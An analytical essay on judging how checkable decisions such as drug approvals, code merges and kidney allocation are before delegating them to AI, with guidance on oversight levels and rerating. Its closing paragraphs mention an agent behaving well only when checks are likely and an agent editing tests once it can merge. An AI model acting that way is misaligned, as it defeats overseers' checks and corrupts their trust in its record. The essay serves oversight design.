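| Decision | Error the team could plant | Error it couldn't plant |
|---|---|---|
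| Merging a code change | A fault copied from an old change | A design that will make later work harder |
| Approving a cancer drug | A survival analysis that leaves out patients who stopped treatment | A rare side effect that the trial was too small to show |
| Releasing a defendant | Overlooking a missed court date in the file | Jailing someone who would have returned |
| Keeping a fund manager | Reporting returns before fees | Mistaking luck for skill |
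| Funding a research programme | Accepting a sample that is far too small | Backing a central idea that is wrong |
| Allocating a donor kidney | Copying a waiting time incorrectly | Passing over a patient who would have gained more years |

If the team tested only the errors in the middle column, it might conclude that all six decisions are fairly easy to check. The team therefore has to state which kind of error each rating covers. A high rating for finding a wrong waiting time shouldn't count as a rating for kidney allocation in general.

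For slow decisions, the team can use old cases with known outcomes. For example, it could give checkers the file that regulators had when they approved a drug in 2010 and ask whether the drug is likely to have serious safety problems.

For noisy decisions, the team can simulate cases in which it knows the right answer for certain. A computer could generate three years of returns for two imaginary fund managers, one with an information ratio of 0.5 and one with no skill. Someone who always picked the manager with the better record would be right about 73% of the time. The result depends on how closely the simulated returns resemble real ones.

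Neither method works for a research programme that a funder refused. A computer can simulate the programme succeeding or failing, but whoever builds the simulation has to assume the result. The rater has to justify a low score by explaining why nobody will find out how the programme would have turned out, and no detection rate will confirm the score.

### Four zones of work

Even an accurate rating doesn't show whether AI can do the work. Catalini and colleagues sort work into four zones by whether AI can do it for less than a person's wage and whether people can afford to check the result.

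| | Checking is affordable | Checking isn't affordable |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| AI is not cheaper than a person | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Checking is affordable if it costs less than a budget, which is either the most anyone would pay for safety or the value of the task. A $40 check is affordable for a task worth $500 but not for one worth $20, so two equally checkable tasks can belong to different zones.

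As AI gets cheaper, a task can also change zones even if its checkability doesn't change. Easily checked work moves from the Human Artisan Zone to the Safe Industrial Zone, where a company would want to delegate first. Work that is hard to check moves from the Pure Tacit Zone to the Runaway Risk Zone, where delegation saves money but mistakes go unnoticed. A low rating with no practical importance may therefore become a serious warning within a year.

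The zones rely on the formula that bases the cost of checking on feedback delay. Adding the cost of labour to the expected losses, as in the fund manager example, would place tasks in the zones more accurately.

### Bands instead of ranks

The evidence on AI raters supports sorting decisions into only a few broad groups, not ranking fifty of them from the first a manager should delegate to the last. In Henseke and colleagues' data, the two more skilled groups of occupations scored an average of 37 percentile points above the two less skilled groups, and the gap was at least 31 points for every model. But two of the nine models reversed the order of the top two groups. Media professionals ranked anywhere from 1st to 15th, partly because the survey included only 34 of them.

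The same thing can happen with the scorecard. Suppose each decision's average score is typically off by half a point. If two decisions truly differ by 0.2 points, like the fund manager and the cancer drug, their scores will be in the right order only about 61% of the time. If they differ by a full point, like the code change and the fund manager, the order will be right about 92% of the time.

Bands such as high, medium and low avoid claiming more than this, but a tiny difference near the edge of a band can move a decision into the next one. A cautious rater can put borderline cases in the lower band until there is more evidence. Defining the bands by measured quantities, such as a cost ratio under 0.1, also helps. If the bands are instead defined by cutoffs on an AI model's scores, the number of decisions in the top band could depend mainly on which model did the rating.

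### Stakes and reversibility

Checkability affects how many mistakes get through, but not how much harm each one does. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, 1% of them are wrong, and a check catches 90% of the wrong ones. Ten mistakes get through. The total loss is $500 if each mistake wastes $50, but 100 years of life if each shortens a patient's life by ten years.

Combining stakes and checkability in one score would hide this difference. A harmless decision that is hard to check could get the same score as a dangerous one that is easy to check, although the first may need only a spending limit and the second needs a check every time.

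If a decision can't be reversed, the rater should give credit only for checks that finish before anyone acts on it. A team can undo a faulty code change a day after the merge, so a check that finishes by then still counts. After a kidney transplant, a check can only improve future decisions, because the transplant service can't take the kidney back.

The table shows how a manager might combine the bands with these separate judgements:

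| Checkability | Mistakes are minor or easy to undo | Mistakes are serious and hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| High | AI acts, and people check a sample | AI acts only after the decision passes a check |
| Medium | AI acts within a limit on possible losses | AI recommends, and a person decides |
| Low | AI acts only in a small trial | A person decides, and AI supplies information |

In the bottom right corner, the person may be no better at the decision than the AI. Keeping a person in charge makes someone responsible and limits how many similar mistakes one system can make at once, but it doesn't make the decision easier to check.

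### When to rate again

Ratings go out of date. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) explains that the most-cited exposure scores describe what a language model could do in early 2023, on tasks with verifiable outputs. Researchers still use them for other purposes, often without repeating the original paper's warnings.

When reviewers adopt new tools, a rater should measure the cost ratio and detection rate again, because the tools can make a decision easier to check. When the decider changes, the rater should test again whether the check survives a determined search for ways to pass it. Planting faults can reveal changes that nobody announced. If reviewers used to catch 16 of 20 planted faults and now catch 9, the drop is probably too large to be luck, and the old rating no longer applies.

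Checkability can also decline because fewer people know how to check. Catalini and colleagues argue that junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, so companies that give this work to AI may later run short of expert checkers. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop" and predict it from a model. A company can watch for it by recording how many people are qualified to check each kind of decision and how many are in training.

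When a new AI model applies an old rubric, the scores can change even if the work hasn't. Yin and her co-authors warn that this introduces a systematic bias. The RL Feasibility Index shows how large the bias could be. GLM-5.3 gives non-physical tasks an average score of 59.6, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gives them 52.0. A company that used Gemini one year and GLM the next might think this work had become much easier for AI to learn.

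To correct for this, the new model should also rate last year's decisions using last year's information. The difference between the two models' ratings of those decisions estimates the bias. But a single correction may not suit every task. Across all occupations, the gap between GLM and Gemini is only 4.1 points, so subtracting 4.1 would correct too little for non-physical tasks and make the zeros for physical tasks negative.

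### Delegating without checking each decision

People often delegate without checking each decision. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that patients rely on doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like, and investors rely on advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. They argue that delegating to an imperfectly aligned AI system can also be rational, depending on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its goals match those of the person delegating, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

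In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would open it. Bob has better information because he learns one of the two values that aren't in the box. If he wanted the same things as Alice, his decisions would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, so he sometimes makes the wrong choice for her. That reduces her average to 1.92, so she does slightly better by deciding herself.

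Whether to delegate also depends on the price. In a second example, the paper concludes that Alice should delegate to Bob for a fixed fee of $50. But at the stated odds, Bob's decisions earn her only about $23 on average before the fee, so she should hire him only if he charges less than that.

Letting an agent make every possible decision is much harder to justify. Herrmann and colleagues prove that this requires nearly perfect alignment. If Alice found out exactly what the agent believed and wanted, she would have to agree with its preference between any two options. Delegating one kind of decision at a time requires much less alignment, because the agent's mistakes on other kinds of decision don't matter.

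Alice doesn't need to check Bob's choices because she already knows how good his information is and how his goals might differ from hers. A company with a new AI agent usually has to find this out. Suppose delegation saves $100 per decision and each bad decision costs $5,000. Delegation then pays if fewer than 2% of decisions are bad. If thorough checks of 150 randomly chosen decisions find no bad ones, the company can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate is below 2%. It can then check far fewer later decisions, as long as the agent and its work stay the same.

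This is a good argument against insisting on a check of every decision, but it is much weaker for decisions that nobody can ever check. The company would have to rely on the agent's record at other tasks and assume that the agent is just as accurate and well aligned where nobody can see its mistakes. An agent that learned to behave well only when a check was likely would have the same record as one that always behaved well.

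Giving an agent more authority can also let it affect things it couldn't before. An agent that has only suggested code changes may be able to edit the tests once it can merge changes itself. Even 150 perfect suggestions would be no evidence of how it would use that ability.
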